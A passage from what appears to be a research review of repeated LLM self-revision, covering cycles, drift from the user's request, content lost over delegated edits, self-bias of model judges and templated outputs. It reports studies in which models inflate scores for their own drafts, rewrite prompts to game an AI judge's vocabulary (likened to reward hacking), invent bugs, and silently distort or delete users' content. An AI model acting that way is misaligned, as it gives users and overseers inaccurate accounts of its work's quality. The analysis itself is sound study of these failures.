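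dₜ ≤ ρᵗ × d₀ + σ × (1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ)

The first term fades, and the second approaches a limit of σ/(1 − ρ). The size of the edits has a bound of the same form, a shrinking term plus a floor, which matches the fitted curve if ρ is about 0.397. Without randomness, σ is zero and the floor disappears, which agrees with the edits nearly vanishing at temperature 0.

The assumption is strong because it rules out cycles. If σ is zero and every round brings the draft closer to x*, the loop can't return to an earlier draft, because that draft would be farther from x*. Geng and colleagues found exact cycles with greedy decoding, so the assumption can't hold for every model and instruction. Wu, Yu and Yin acknowledge that shrinking edits in a single trajectory don't prove that it holds for polishing. They suggest starting from several different drafts and checking whether they become more alike at the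 predicted rate.

### Why some loops settle and others alternate

The two sets of experiments differ most obviously in their instructions, and each instruction favoured the result that was observed. Paraphrasing requires new wording in every round, so a model that returned the text unchanged would fail the task. If the model obeys and its output is deterministic, the revisions can only end in a cycle. Wu and colleagues instead told GPT-5.5 to revise only when this produced a real improvement, to leave optimal sentences alone and to avoid needless synonyms.

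A model can also settle without being told that it may leave the text alone. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 revise 230 Java files for five rounds at temperature 0, with only the instruction "Refactor this code for improved readability." They did not show the model its earlier versions. The share of unchanged lines was 45% in the first round, then 76%, 86%, 89% and 92%. The code also settled when they first replaced its names with meaningless ones or deleted its comments, although the model then made different changes.

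When the instruction emphasised variable and method names, GPT-5.1 sometimes renamed them back and forth. Several names for the same thing in a program are usually equally good, so asking for better names is close to asking for a paraphrase. Peitek and colleagues compared each version with all earlier ones to catch these reversals, because comparing only neighbouring versions would show a change from A to B and back to A as two ordinary edits.

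Models may keep revising even when they are allowed to leave the text alone. Wang-Lin and colleagues gave two small models 800 C++ programs, some correct and some not, and let them reply "None" if they found no bugs. The models still reported bugs in correct programs. In trajectories that started from correct code at temperature 0, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, making one small edit at a time, broke a working program in 29.3% of rounds and repaired a broken one in 6.2%.

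The size of the permitted edit made a large difference. Small edits led to more and longer cycles than rewriting the whole file, and Gemini's breakage rate was only 16.5% with whole-file rewriting. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that the model tends toward one version of a given program. It would produce that version directly when rewriting the whole file, but when limited to a few lines, it would create mismatches with the rest of the code and then have to repair them. This hypothesis is plausible and would also explain why whole abstracts settle quickly, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

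Some loops only appear to settle. In the small-edit version of the experiment, the model had to quote the lines it was replacing. If it misquoted them, the program couldn't apply the edit and the code stayed the same. The trajectory then counted as a fixed point, even though the model had proposed a change. In other cases, the model reported a bug but replaced the code with an identical copy.

A model can also settle because it has stopped looking for errors. Wang-Lin and colleagues computed a vector that separates code Qwen2.5 7B treats as buggy from code it treats as correct. When they subtracted half of this vector from the model's internal activations, the model stopped editing, so it preserved every correct program but repaired none of the incorrect ones.

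Randomness matters too, but its effect depends on what counts as a repeat. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase 450 sentences for 500 rounds at a temperature of 0.7. Between rounds 451 and 500, 66% to 76% of the sequences of rephrasings, depending on the sentences' source, still produced at least one sentence that had not appeared before. Only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three or fewer versions.

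These results can be compatible with the persistent cycles that Wang and colleagues found, because a loop can keep producing new sentences that stay close to a few earlier ones. Geng and colleagues counted a repeat only if every character matched, so a sentence with one added comma counted as new, whereas Wang and colleagues measured how similar the sentences were. Wang and colleagues also generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable one, which removes much of the randomness.

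Experiments with very short programs support this reading. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) repeatedly asked models to mutate a program that steers an agent around a grid. They ran each loop for 300 rounds at a temperature of 1.0 and accepted every valid program. In 87% of the loops, over 93% of the mutations led to a program structure that had already appeared. Most of the variation was small substitutions within the same structure, such as "left" for "right".

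Some repetition is inevitable because small programs have relatively few possible structures. But a conventional method that replaced random parts of the program did not converge to a similar degree, so the repetition came mostly from the models. This happened even though the task called for variation and the sampling was fairly random.

### Convergence of moral self-correction

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, studied whether repeated requests to be less harmful also lead to a stable result. In their detoxification task, a small model, Zephyr 7B, completed sentences whose openings were likely to lead to toxic language. In each later round, it had to judge the toxicity of its last completion and write a less toxic one. Toxicity fell and then levelled off within about six rounds on average.

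Performance on two multiple-choice tasks peaked after the first round and stayed at that level. In one, the model answered questions that invite social stereotypes, where the right answer was always that the text didn't give enough information to tell. In the other, a test of defences against jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards), the model judged whether its previous response described harmful behaviour.

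Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater complexity of free text. Another possible explanation is that the multiple-choice prompts let the model keep its answer if it was confident, while the detoxification prompt required a new completion every time. The measures also differ. For detoxification, "convergence" means that the toxicity score stopped falling, though the wording could still change in every round. A score already near zero also cannot fall much further.

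Liu and colleagues propose that answers converge because the instruction activates a moral concept inside the model, the concept lowers the model's uncertainty, and lower uncertainty makes the output stable. They measured uncertainty by how much the meaning varied between sampled answers for free text, and by the probabilities of the options for multiple choice. Uncertainty fell over the rounds in both cases.

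The timing only partly fits this explanation. Toxicity levelled off after about six rounds, but uncertainty kept falling until about the tenth. Liu and colleagues reply that a moderate level of uncertainty may already be low enough to stabilise the output. That is possible, but the explanation is harder to test unless they specify that level in advance.

They also used changes in the moral concept to predict whether uncertainty would rise or fall between two rounds, and were right 83% of the time. This shows that the two are related, but not that one causes the other. Both change as the rounds go on, so a classifier could do well by detecting which of the two rounds came later. Settling could also lower uncertainty, because a conversation full of similar answers makes the next answer easier to predict.

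In the paraphrasing cycles, the models also became more certain of their next version over the rounds, yet the text kept alternating. Low uncertainty makes the sequence of drafts predictable, but it doesn't show that the text has reached a fixed point. In a perfect cycle, a model can be completely certain of its next draft and still change the text every time.

Liu and colleagues also claim that the moral concept, once activated, is irreversible. To measure it, they trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text and compared the model's internal activations with the direction the classifier had learned. When every round used the same moral instruction, the activations moved away from toxicity and stayed there. But when rounds 2, 5 and 8 included an instruction to be more toxic, the activations immediately moved sharply towards toxicity, even after rounds with only moral instructions.

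This is a reversal in the ordinary sense of the word. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the concept stays stable as long as the instruction stays the same. Earlier moral rounds did little to protect the model against a single contrary instruction, so developers shouldn't assume that a long run of harmless revisions will keep the next one harmless.

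## Drift from the original request

Repeated revision can settle on an answer that doesn't do what the user asked. In an example from the paper *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that were no longer diabetic. Its first draft, "we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", reversed the facts. After two rounds of self-criticism, it wrote "we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes", which is close to the first draft and just as wrong. In another run, a separate program that could see a correct translation marked the errors. GPT-4 then changed most of the sentence in two rounds and got it almost entirely right.

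Drift is growing distance between the current draft and the original request. The corrected translation differs greatly from the first draft, but it did not drift, because it came closer to the request. Javaji and colleagues use "drift from origin" to mean distance from the first answer. By that measure, the corrected translation would have drifted more than the wrong one.

The two distances are related, though. Let d be the distance between two texts, and let D(y) be the distance from a draft y to the nearest text that fully meets the request. Then:

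D(yₜ) ≤ d(yₜ, y₀) + D(y₀)

A draft that has changed little from a good first answer therefore can't have drifted far from the request, but even a heavily changed draft may still meet it, because many different texts can. Nobody can calculate D for an open-ended request, so researchers measure parts of it, such as length or the share of required points that a draft still covers.

### Changed questions, growing texts and lost content

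Over repeated revisions, an answer can drift toward a different question. Javaji and colleagues first asked models for scientific ideas that were both original and feasible, in 100 to 200 words. In one version of the experiment, every later instruction asked only for more novelty. The ideas scored higher on originality in the early rounds but became less feasible over time. The models followed the later instruction, which was their only input besides their last draft. Similarly, in constitutional AI, revisions that make answers less harmful can lower their helpfulness scores.

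A text can also grow beyond what was requested. In the same experiment, Llama 3.1 8B's final ideas were over 16 times as long as its first ones, and on programming tasks, vague requests for improvement made Claude Sonnet 4's code over 40 times longer. Even a single edit can change more than it needs to. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a short function that needed a one-line fix. The model deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that no test required. Its version and the one-line fix both passed all the tests, but a person would have much more to review in GPT-5.4's.

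Revision can also alter or remove content that the user wanted to keep. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had five research agents (systems that search the web and write long reports) revise their own work. When the feedback named one missing point, the agents added it over 90% of the time. But they also removed or weakened 24% to 39% of the points the previous draft had covered.

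Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to self-revision, in which they only told the agents to reflect on the report and revise it. The agents damaged 8.5% to 20.5% of the points the report had covered. Total coverage changed little for most agents, so they must have gained coverage of other points. Some of the damage may be noise, because a language model graded each point as absent, partly covered or fully covered, and any drop in a point's grade counted as damage.

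### Why later rounds move away from the request

In each round, the model revises the latest draft to address the latest critique. The original request affects the result only if it is still in the prompt, and even then the other text in the prompt also influences the revision. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related problem in AI agents, in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task. Addressing the latest critique can be such a subgoal. If the critique includes a request for more detail, the model may add detail to a text that was supposed to be short. The next critique, of the longer draft, may then include a request for evidence to support the new detail.

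Revision also changes passages that may not need it. In a study of literary translation, *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 changed 21% to 25% of the words when it revised its drafts. Its confidence in a word barely predicted whether it would change that word (0.49 to 0.52 on a measure where 0.5 is chance). This suggests that the model was rewriting the whole text instead of looking for weak spots, though it doesn't show that the changes were unnecessary, because a model can be confident in a word that is wrong.

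Models may also follow criticism that they can tell is wrong. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five coding models faulty programs along with a diagnosis that blamed the wrong part of the code. When asked separately, the models usually recognised that the diagnosis was wrong, but they still followed it when repairing the code. The team then took programs that had become worse and gave the models a new wrong diagnosis in each of up to five further rounds. The models then had up to five rounds to repair the damage on their own, but in most cases the result was no better than the original faulty program.

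These results probably overstate how often damage is permanent, because the later tests included only programs that the models had already failed to fix. The wrong diagnoses came from people and another model, so the experiment shows how models respond to bad criticism but not how often they produce it themselves.

Small losses can add up if later rounds don't restore what earlier ones removed. If each round keeps 97% of the remaining requested content, about 74% is left after ten rounds. Someone who compared each draft only with the one before it might approve every change without noticing the total loss.

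### Repeated edits to delegated documents

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how errors build up when a model repeatedly edits documents for a user. It used pairs of instructions in which the second reverses the first. For example, a model split an organisation's accounts into separate files by expense type, then merged them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original content.

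The team tested 19 models on 310 sets of documents and tasks from 52 fields, including programming, crystallography and music notation. Each run had ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. For every edit, the model started a new session and received the current documents and some irrelevant ones, but no earlier versions. A program written for each field then compared the result with the original. For a recipe, it compared ingredients, steps and tips, so 0.2 kg of butter counted the same as 200 g.

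| Model | Content score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The average loss was 25% for the three best models and about 50% for all 19. Early scores predicted later ones poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. In a longer test of four models, scores were still falling after 100 edits, though more slowly, and GPT-5.4 was below 60%. Results depended heavily on the field. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved Python programs almost perfectly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

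Drops of at least 10 points caused about 80% of the total loss. A few round trips lost 10 to 30 points or more, while many lost almost nothing, so the averages suggest a slow erosion that most individual runs did not show. The example of a steady 3% loss per round therefore describes this experiment poorly. Weaker models mainly deleted content. Frontier models mostly kept it but distorted it, which is arguably harder for a user to notice because nothing is visibly missing.

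This experiment tests successive delegated edits rather than self-critique, so its rates of loss don't carry over directly to self-revision. The instructions required the models to restructure whole documents, while a loop that polishes a text can leave most of it alone. Newer models probably also lose less, because scores rose so much in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. But a self-revision loop that shows the model only its latest draft has the same weakness, because the model can't restore content it no longer sees. The results are also a good reason to test more than one or two rounds.

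### Invented problems, growing scope and lack of restraint

In *Autoreason*, SHL0MS and Hermes Agent (2026) studied loops closer to ordinary self-revision, running four different prompts for 15 rounds each. They attribute the failures of such loops to models inventing problems in their critiques, widening the scope of the text with each revision, and almost never declining to make changes.

Models also invented problems when Wang-Lin and colleagues had them look for bugs in correct programs. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent, drawing partly on earlier research, attribute such invented problems to sycophancy, the tendency of models to comply at the expense of accuracy.

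The evidence for growing scope is more direct, because words can be counted without a judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly criticised and revised a startup pitch with a 500-word limit, it ended with 932 words. On two other tasks with limits of 500 and 600 words, the loops with the most critical prompts ended with 1,467 to 2,773 words. A panel of seven AI judges ranked these loops in the bottom two places on all three tasks. However, the critique-and-revise loop came first on an open-ended task. Growth may do little harm when the request sets no limit, although AI judges also tend to favour longer texts.

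Asking a model to make only small changes did not reliably keep them small. Claude Haiku 3.5, told to make minimal improvements and preserve what worked, cut a marketing plan from 205 words to 78 over 15 rounds. Under harsher prompts, it shortened a pitch by 70% and a policy by 59%. The same kind of loop can therefore make text too long or too short, depending on the model.

A model may also keep rewriting when nothing is known to be wrong. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly revised a set of instructions, and about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new. It described the 50th version as a "remarkable evolution", though it had mostly swapped labels and adjectives, such as "Enhanced" for "Unbounded".

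Checking each new version against the last may not prevent drift. In one run with Sonnet 4.6, a panel of judges chose between the current text and two new versions in each of 50 rounds, and kept the current text only 12% of the time. A separate panel then ranked the final text last, behind the texts from all four simple loops. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent concluded that each choice could be right on its own while the text as a whole got worse. This was a single task, but it shows why it is useful to compare versions with the original request even when every step seems to be an improvement.

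### When the model's own score drifts

A revision loop can also go wrong because its judge becomes less accurate. Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task better. It can happen in the loop, without any training, if the model revises its text to satisfy an unreliable judge.

The Yoruba translation is a small example. Scores ran from −25 (very bad) to 0 (perfect). GPT-4 rated the first three drafts −11, −10 and 0, while humans rated them −11, −12 and −11. GPT-4 gave the third draft a perfect score even though it still had the facts backwards.

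*Pride and Prejudice* reports the same pattern on a larger scale. Six models translated 100 sentences from each of four languages into English and revised them for ten rounds. The paper measures self-bias as the average difference between a model's score for its own work and the true quality:

self-bias = average of (own score − true score)

The study usually estimated true quality with an automatic measure, but a graduate student also graded samples of Yoruba translations. By the student's grades, GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 points before revision to 14.6 after ten rounds, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. None of the models' translations measurably improved. An automatic measure of fluency did rise, so the models may have rated smoother English as better translation.

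Some of this growth was automatic, because the loop accepted a revision only if it raised the model's own score. The rule also favours drafts with errors that the model overlooks. In another experiment in the paper, models generated several independent translations and picked the one they rated highest. LLaMA2 7B's self-bias was 8.75 with one translation but 20.9 when it chose from 32. Selection by an unreliable judge can therefore inflate scores even without revision.

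*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports similar inflation when judges without a reference answer pick the best of 16 programs. Llama and Mistral judges went from rejecting too many programs to accepting too many when the wording of their instructions changed from strict to lenient, though the programs and the tests of whether they worked stayed the same.

Models may also prefer their own style. *Pride and Prejudice* found that models inflated their scores for another system's translations more after paraphrasing them. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that the judge's uncertainty explains much of this apparent self-preference. Correcting for how well a judge of similar ability would do removed 99% of it on a set of mathematics problems, though it remained statistically significant for 7 of 11 models on a general knowledge test. A revision loop can therefore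 go wrong because the judge is uncertain, even if it doesn't favor its own writing.

In the college essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, how much GPT-3.5 inflated its grades depended on the criterion. The team ran 23 essays through four versions of the loop, and three human annotators graded each draft. Human and machine grades both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, human grades either levelled off after one round or later fell.

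Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and the judge miss the same flaws because they are the same model. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model did not inflate its grades outside the loop.

A judge that inflates every score by the same amount still ranks all versions correctly, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Inflation is harmful when it differs between versions, because a worse draft can then beat a better one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a revised prompt that raised the share of explanations an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system became no more precise at identifying defects. The paper calls the change "semantically vacuous" and likens it to reward hacking in self-refinement. This loop revised a reusable prompt instead of a single answer, so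 the flaw would affect every later output.

Revision can make a text look better while it becomes less reliable. When Chen and colleagues told Perplexity's research agent to reflect and revise, its presentation scores rose by 2.5 to 6.0 points on three sets of questions, but the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 56 to 67 points.

Rising scores can also reflect real improvement. *MaRGen* (2025), which describes a system that writes market research reports, tested whether its reviewer model gave later drafts higher scores simply because they were later. A model that wasn't told which round each report came from still favored later ones, and a brief human inspection supported this result. That makes the explanation unlikely, though the models could still share a bias toward longer or more polished reports.

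### Remedies for drift

The simplest remedy is to repeat the request. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had three models play customers with a specific goal and reminded them of it at the fourth and seventh turns. They measured drift as the difference between a model's predictions and GPT-4.1's. For Llama 3.1 8B, reminders lowered the estimated long-run difference from 20.4 to 17.6. A judge's scores for the three models rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

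Drift also levelled off without reminders, unlike the document losses that Laban and colleagues measured. One likely reason is that the models could still see the earlier conversation, while the document editors saw only the latest version. Dongre and colleagues argue that something pulls the models back towards the goal, because large differences tended to shrink in the next turn. This is weak evidence, since an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one even when the variation is random.

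Repeating the request may not fully prevent drift if older text stays in the prompt. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on conversations in which users changed or withdrew parts of a task. Giving the models the exact final request helped, but they still did worse than when they received it in a single message. The research agents that Chen and colleagues tested damaged their reports even though they still had the original question. Extensive changes to the prompts and a separate agent for revisions did not solve the problem.

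Asking a model to preserve the text can reduce unnecessary changes in a single edit. Zhu and colleagues tested 50 model configurations on 400 faulty programs and measured how much more code each one changed than necessary, as a share of the program. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. It is unclear how well this works over many rounds, and Haiku's shrinking marketing plan is evidence that it can fail with weaker models.

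Another approach is to apply all the criticism to the original text instead of editing the latest draft, so that errors from intermediate drafts would have less chance to build up. The document experiment indirectly supports this, since GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% in one round trip but 28.5% in ten. But Laban and colleagues did not test this approach, and making ten changes at once is probably harder than making one.

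*CRAFTER* (2026), a system for drawing scientific figures, keeps a specification of the figure and turns each criticism into a defined change, such as resizing a named element. It redraws the figure from the updated specification and checks it against the user's original input. The paper argues that free-text corrections can conflict, as when "enlarge the title" is followed by "reduce white space", and that the figure then becomes less faithful even though no single round looks wrong. Removing any one of the system's main components lowered its overall quality scores by 5.0 to 8.9 points, but these scores don't measure drift separately. The method may be harder to apply to prose, which has fewer clearly separate parts.

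More precise editing tools may not be enough to prevent drift. Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for editing files and running code, and the models' final scores fell by 6 points on average. The tools were basic, and better ones might help.

Drift is not inevitable, however. Wu and colleagues report that when GPT-5.5 polished scientific abstracts for ten rounds, a Gemini judge gave every version it checked a perfect score for technical accuracy. Conditions were favourable, because the texts were short and the instructions allowed the model to leave good sentences alone. The judge may also have missed some changes. Laban and colleagues found that general-purpose similarity measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, explained at most 25% of the variation in their own measure of preserved content.

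## Templated outputs: when different prompts end in the same text

Repeated revision can make answers to different prompts resemble one another, even when each answer stays close to its own prompt. Answers are templated when they share stock phrases, structure or closing lines even though the prompts differ. For example, a cake recipe and a summary of tax law might both end with an offer of further help and "Have a great day!"

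This is different from a text settling. Let yᵢ,ₜ be the draft for prompt i after t rounds, and d the distance between two texts. The two conditions are:

Settling: d(yᵢ,ₜ, yᵢ,ₜ₊₁) approaches zero for each prompt i

Growing alike: d(yᵢ,ₜ, yⱼ,ₜ) falls over the rounds for different prompts i and j

The 50 scientific abstracts polished by GPT-5.5 all settled, but Wu and colleagues compared each abstract only with its own earlier and later versions, so their edit distances don't measure whether the abstracts also came to resemble one another. Texts can settle without becoming more alike, as they would if a model returned every draft unchanged.

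### How revision could make texts alike

A revision loop applies the same instruction to every draft, and the model tends to replace unusual wording with more probable wording. Some additions also satisfy almost any critique. For example, a model can respond to criticism of a medical, legal or financial answer by recommending professional advice, without identifying what was wrong.

The best evidence that models' revisions share a direction comes from a single round of revision. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, each with expert feedback. It compared the students' own revisions with those of three language models given the same first drafts and feedback. The students made small revisions that changed the meaning in various directions. All three models made larger revisions, mostly in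 the same direction, which moved the essays into a region that no human essay had occupied. The shifts were large even when the models were asked for minimal edits.

Revision makes texts more alike only if it moves them towards a common point. If it moves every text by the same step, the distances between them stay the same. If each round moved every text 20% of the way to a common point, only 11% of the original distance between them would be left after ten rounds. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the essays became less diverse, so there was some narrowing as well as a common shift. But the results cover only one round, so we can't tell whether the narrowing would continue, and all the essays were about the same subject.

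How much rewriting makes texts alike depends on the model. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured the style of personal narratives before and after rewriting, partly by how often short sequences of letters occurred. Claude and especially Gemini pushed the narratives strongly towards a common style, while GPT-5.4 preserved more of what made each one recognisable.

A single revision seems to homogenise style much more than content. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) tested this on pairs of peer reviews of the same scientific papers. When a model polished the language of both reviews, the overlap between their criticisms rose by only 0.5 points. Rewriting both from outlines raised it by 0.9 points. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) likewise found that rewritten texts stayed close in meaning to their originals across seven datasets. This is compatible with the essay results,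 because many small changes in meaning can still be in the same direction.

### Measuring likeness from round to round

Two common measures of likeness are Self-BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that each text shares with the others in a set, and embedding similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors for two texts' meanings. To find out whether revision makes answers alike, researchers could calculate the average similarity after every round:

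Lₜ = average of cos(yᵢ,ₜ, yⱼ,ₜ) over all pairs of different prompts

If Lₜ rises above its value at round 0, the answers are becoming more alike. The starting value matters because a model's first answers already share a style. Lₜ is an average, so it can miss a template. If 1,000 long answers all gain the same closing line, their similarity in meaning may hardly change, so it would help to count the most common closing lines too.

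Studies that track similarity between answers to different prompts across rounds of self-critique appear to be very rare, even among the many papers on self-revision from 2025 and 2026. Most work on diversity measures something else. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), for example, compares several answers to the same prompt. On a news-summary task, one diversity score fell from 1.09 for a model before instruction training to 0.72 for the finished version. The model's summaries of the same article became more alike, but this score doesn't measure whether its summaries of different articles did too.

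The closest substitute is an experiment without critiques. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave six models 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts. In each chain, a model rephrased a text, took inspiration from it or continued it, then did the same to the result, for 50 rounds. The team ran every chain five times and measured each version's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

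For each property, they fitted a line that predicts its final value from its initial value:

final value = I + s × initial value

The slope s is the fraction of the initial difference between texts that remains. If s is 0.2, texts that started 0.5 apart in positivity end 0.1 apart on average. The team calls 1 − s the strength of the attraction and I/(1 − s) the value the texts are pulled towards.

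The slope was between −1 and 1 for every combination of model, task and property, so initial differences always shrank. This is a weak test, because random errors in measuring the initial texts would also push the slope below 1. Comparing conditions is more informative. Continuing a text produced the strongest attraction and rephrasing it the weakest, which suggests that vague instructions to improve a text are riskier than narrow ones. Toxicity quickly narrowed to almost zero, while positivity largely kept its original spread when the models only rephrased.

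These results show that some properties converge across different texts, but not that the texts become templated. Two polite texts can both have a toxicity of zero without sharing a sentence. The properties also don't always converge to a single value. With two Llama models, positivity ended up in two separate clusters.

More randomness did not prevent the convergence. In a test with Llama 3 8B, Perez and colleagues found that raising the temperature strengthened the attraction when the model rephrased a text or took inspiration from it, and made little difference when the model continued the text. They suggest that randomness loosens the constraints of the task, so the model's own tendencies affect the output more. A high temperature may therefore produce more varied versions of one text and still make different texts more alike.

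*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) provides a more direct comparison for repeated training, reporting that the divergence between five separate training runs fell from 0.042 to 0.019 over ten generations. These figures can't be applied to revision rounds, which involve no training, but a similar plot of divergence by round would be useful.

### Agreeable text added to a harmful draft

A model can answer a critique by adding acceptable text without removing the problem. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, had Mistral 7B repeatedly revise its answers to make them less toxic. In one example, the first draft reported that the footballer Hope Solo had called Sweden's team "a bunch of cowards". The second draft kept this and added that many people considered the statement toxic and that Solo had apologised. The third kept all of it and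 added a sentence about the effect of her behaviour on her team and the sport.

The model followed a similar course on 87% of 300 randomly chosen prompts. On the rest, it gave no meaningful answer, repeated the question or returned the same answer every time. The added sentences differ with the subject, but the output is templated by the definition above because its structure stays the same: an unchanged statement followed by disapproval and context.

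The loop still lowered the toxicity score. One likely reason is that the score covers the whole text, so polite additions can dilute an offensive phrase. The longer draft may then pass a check even though it contains every word of the original.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model does not recognise what is immoral in its answer. The example only weakly supports this, because the offensive words are a quotation in a news report. A human editor might also keep them and add context. A better test would use insults in the model's own voice, where there is no good reason to keep them. The claim about the apology is a separate problem, since the first draft did not mention an apology and the model had no source to check.

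### Formulaic papers after three rounds

Revision does not necessarily make writing more formulaic. In *Science or Slop?*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 revise 390 AI-written scientific papers for three rounds. They matched each paper with a human-written one on a similar topic and measured six faults that are more common in AI-written papers. These include sentences that repeat an earlier section almost word for word, tables that no other section mentions, and citations listed one by one without explaining how they relate.

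The table shows how far the papers were from the human average on each of six faults. Positive numbers mean more of the fault than in human papers, and negative numbers mean less. The total adds up the six distances, ignoring their signs.

| Method | Repeated sentences | Objects no other section mentions | Isolated citations | Total distance, six faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | +0.399 | +0.201 | +0.289 | 1.780 |
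| General request, plain prompt | +0.314 | +0.193 | +0.279 | 1.682 |
| General request, Claude Code | +0.191 | +0.180 | +0.188 | 1.395 |
| List of detected faults | −0.400 | −0.660 | −0.411 | 2.307 |
| List of faults, edits checked against records | +0.100 | +0.078 | +0.085 | 0.519 |

A general request to improve the paper reduced the total distance by 6% with a plain prompt and by 22% with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit files directly. Most of the formulaic patterns therefore remained after three rounds, but they did not increase overall.

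Telling the model exactly which faults a program had detected made the papers less like human ones. One paper had a table that no other section mentioned. In response, the model added references to three sections, three tables and two figures throughout the conclusion. The score for this fault improved, but most of the references were only pointers to other parts of the paper, so the specific critique had replaced one formula with another.

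The most successful method also gave the model a list of faults, but a second model checked every edit against the original paper and the experiment's records, and undid unsupported changes. Oh and colleagues report that this left 63% less distance than Claude Code did. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the second model, Claude Sonnet 5, is more capable than the editor, and the simpler methods could not fix faults in the figures without access to them.

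A paper can also improve one of its six scores with a stock phrase. A paper with no concrete example of its results gets the worst score for that fault, but the score is halved if the paper states that nobody kept or inspected individual cases. The model's instructions recommend this statement when the records contain no example. The statement is honest and useful to readers, but recommending it could put nearly the same sentence into many papers. Neither this problem nor the missing figures affect the three faults in the table, and on those the checked method still left 53% less distance than Claude Code.

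These measures describe patterns within each paper and don't measure how similar the papers are to each other. Because AI wrote the first draft of every paper, the experiment also can't show whether repeated revision would make human-written papers formulaic.

### Endless pleasantries in a trained model

When a model is trained on revised answers, it can learn a pattern that many of them share. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the constitutional AI method with Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model than the one used in the original work. Zhang first trained the model on about 10,000 answers to harmful questions, which it had revised using randomly chosen principles. Zhang then trained it on pairs of new answers, with GPT-4o's choice of the less harmful answer in each pair.

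The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, but the final model sometimes could not end an answer. It offered further help and wished the user a great day with a smiley, over and over. Zhang found that many of the revisions in the training data contained repeated emojis. Zhang's explanation is that the small model learned this repetition too well and began to repeat whole sentences too.

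The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Zhang did not train a second model on the same data without the emojis, and the model repeated polite sentences as well as emojis. It may have learned those sentences directly from the revisions. The loops also appeared in the final model, after the training on pairs, so that stage could have caused or strengthened them. Repeated rounds of revision do not explain the pattern either, because the procedure Zhang describes has one critique and one revision per question.

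Zhang also argues that the original model avoided the problem because it was larger. But the two projects used different models, revisions and training methods, so size is only one possible reason.

In a later course report, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang tested a remedy. GPT-4o-mini cleaned the revisions before the first stage of training and the answer pairs before the second, about 22,000 texts in all. It removed emojis, repeated sentences, multiple sign-offs, stray foreign characters and unfinished endings, but had to keep each answer's meaning and any refusal. Training on the cleaned texts was stable.

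This still doesn't isolate the effect of the emojis, because the cleaning removed everything at once and no new model was trained on uncleaned data. It also doesn't show that the loops are gone, because training curves measure how the model handles fixed texts, and loops arise when it writes its own. Zhang prepared a test of the finished models but did not report the results.

That test includes three measures of repetition. The first is the share of repeated word sequences:

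rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-word sequences / total number of n-word sequences)

"Have a great day have a great day" contains seven two-word sequences, four of them distinct, so its rep-2 is 3/7, or 0.43. The second measure, distinct-n, is the reverse and falls as text becomes more repetitive. The third, the tail-loop rate, is the share of answers that end with a sentence or four-word sequence already used earlier in the same answer. It would detect the repeated pleasantries, but not a model that ended every answer with a single "Have a great day!"

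A convincing test would be to train four models on the same revisions, one with nothing removed, one with only emojis removed, one with only sign-offs removed, and one with both removed, and compare their tail-loop rates. If removing only the emojis ended the loops, Zhang's account would be much stronger.

### Stock phrases from reinforcement learning

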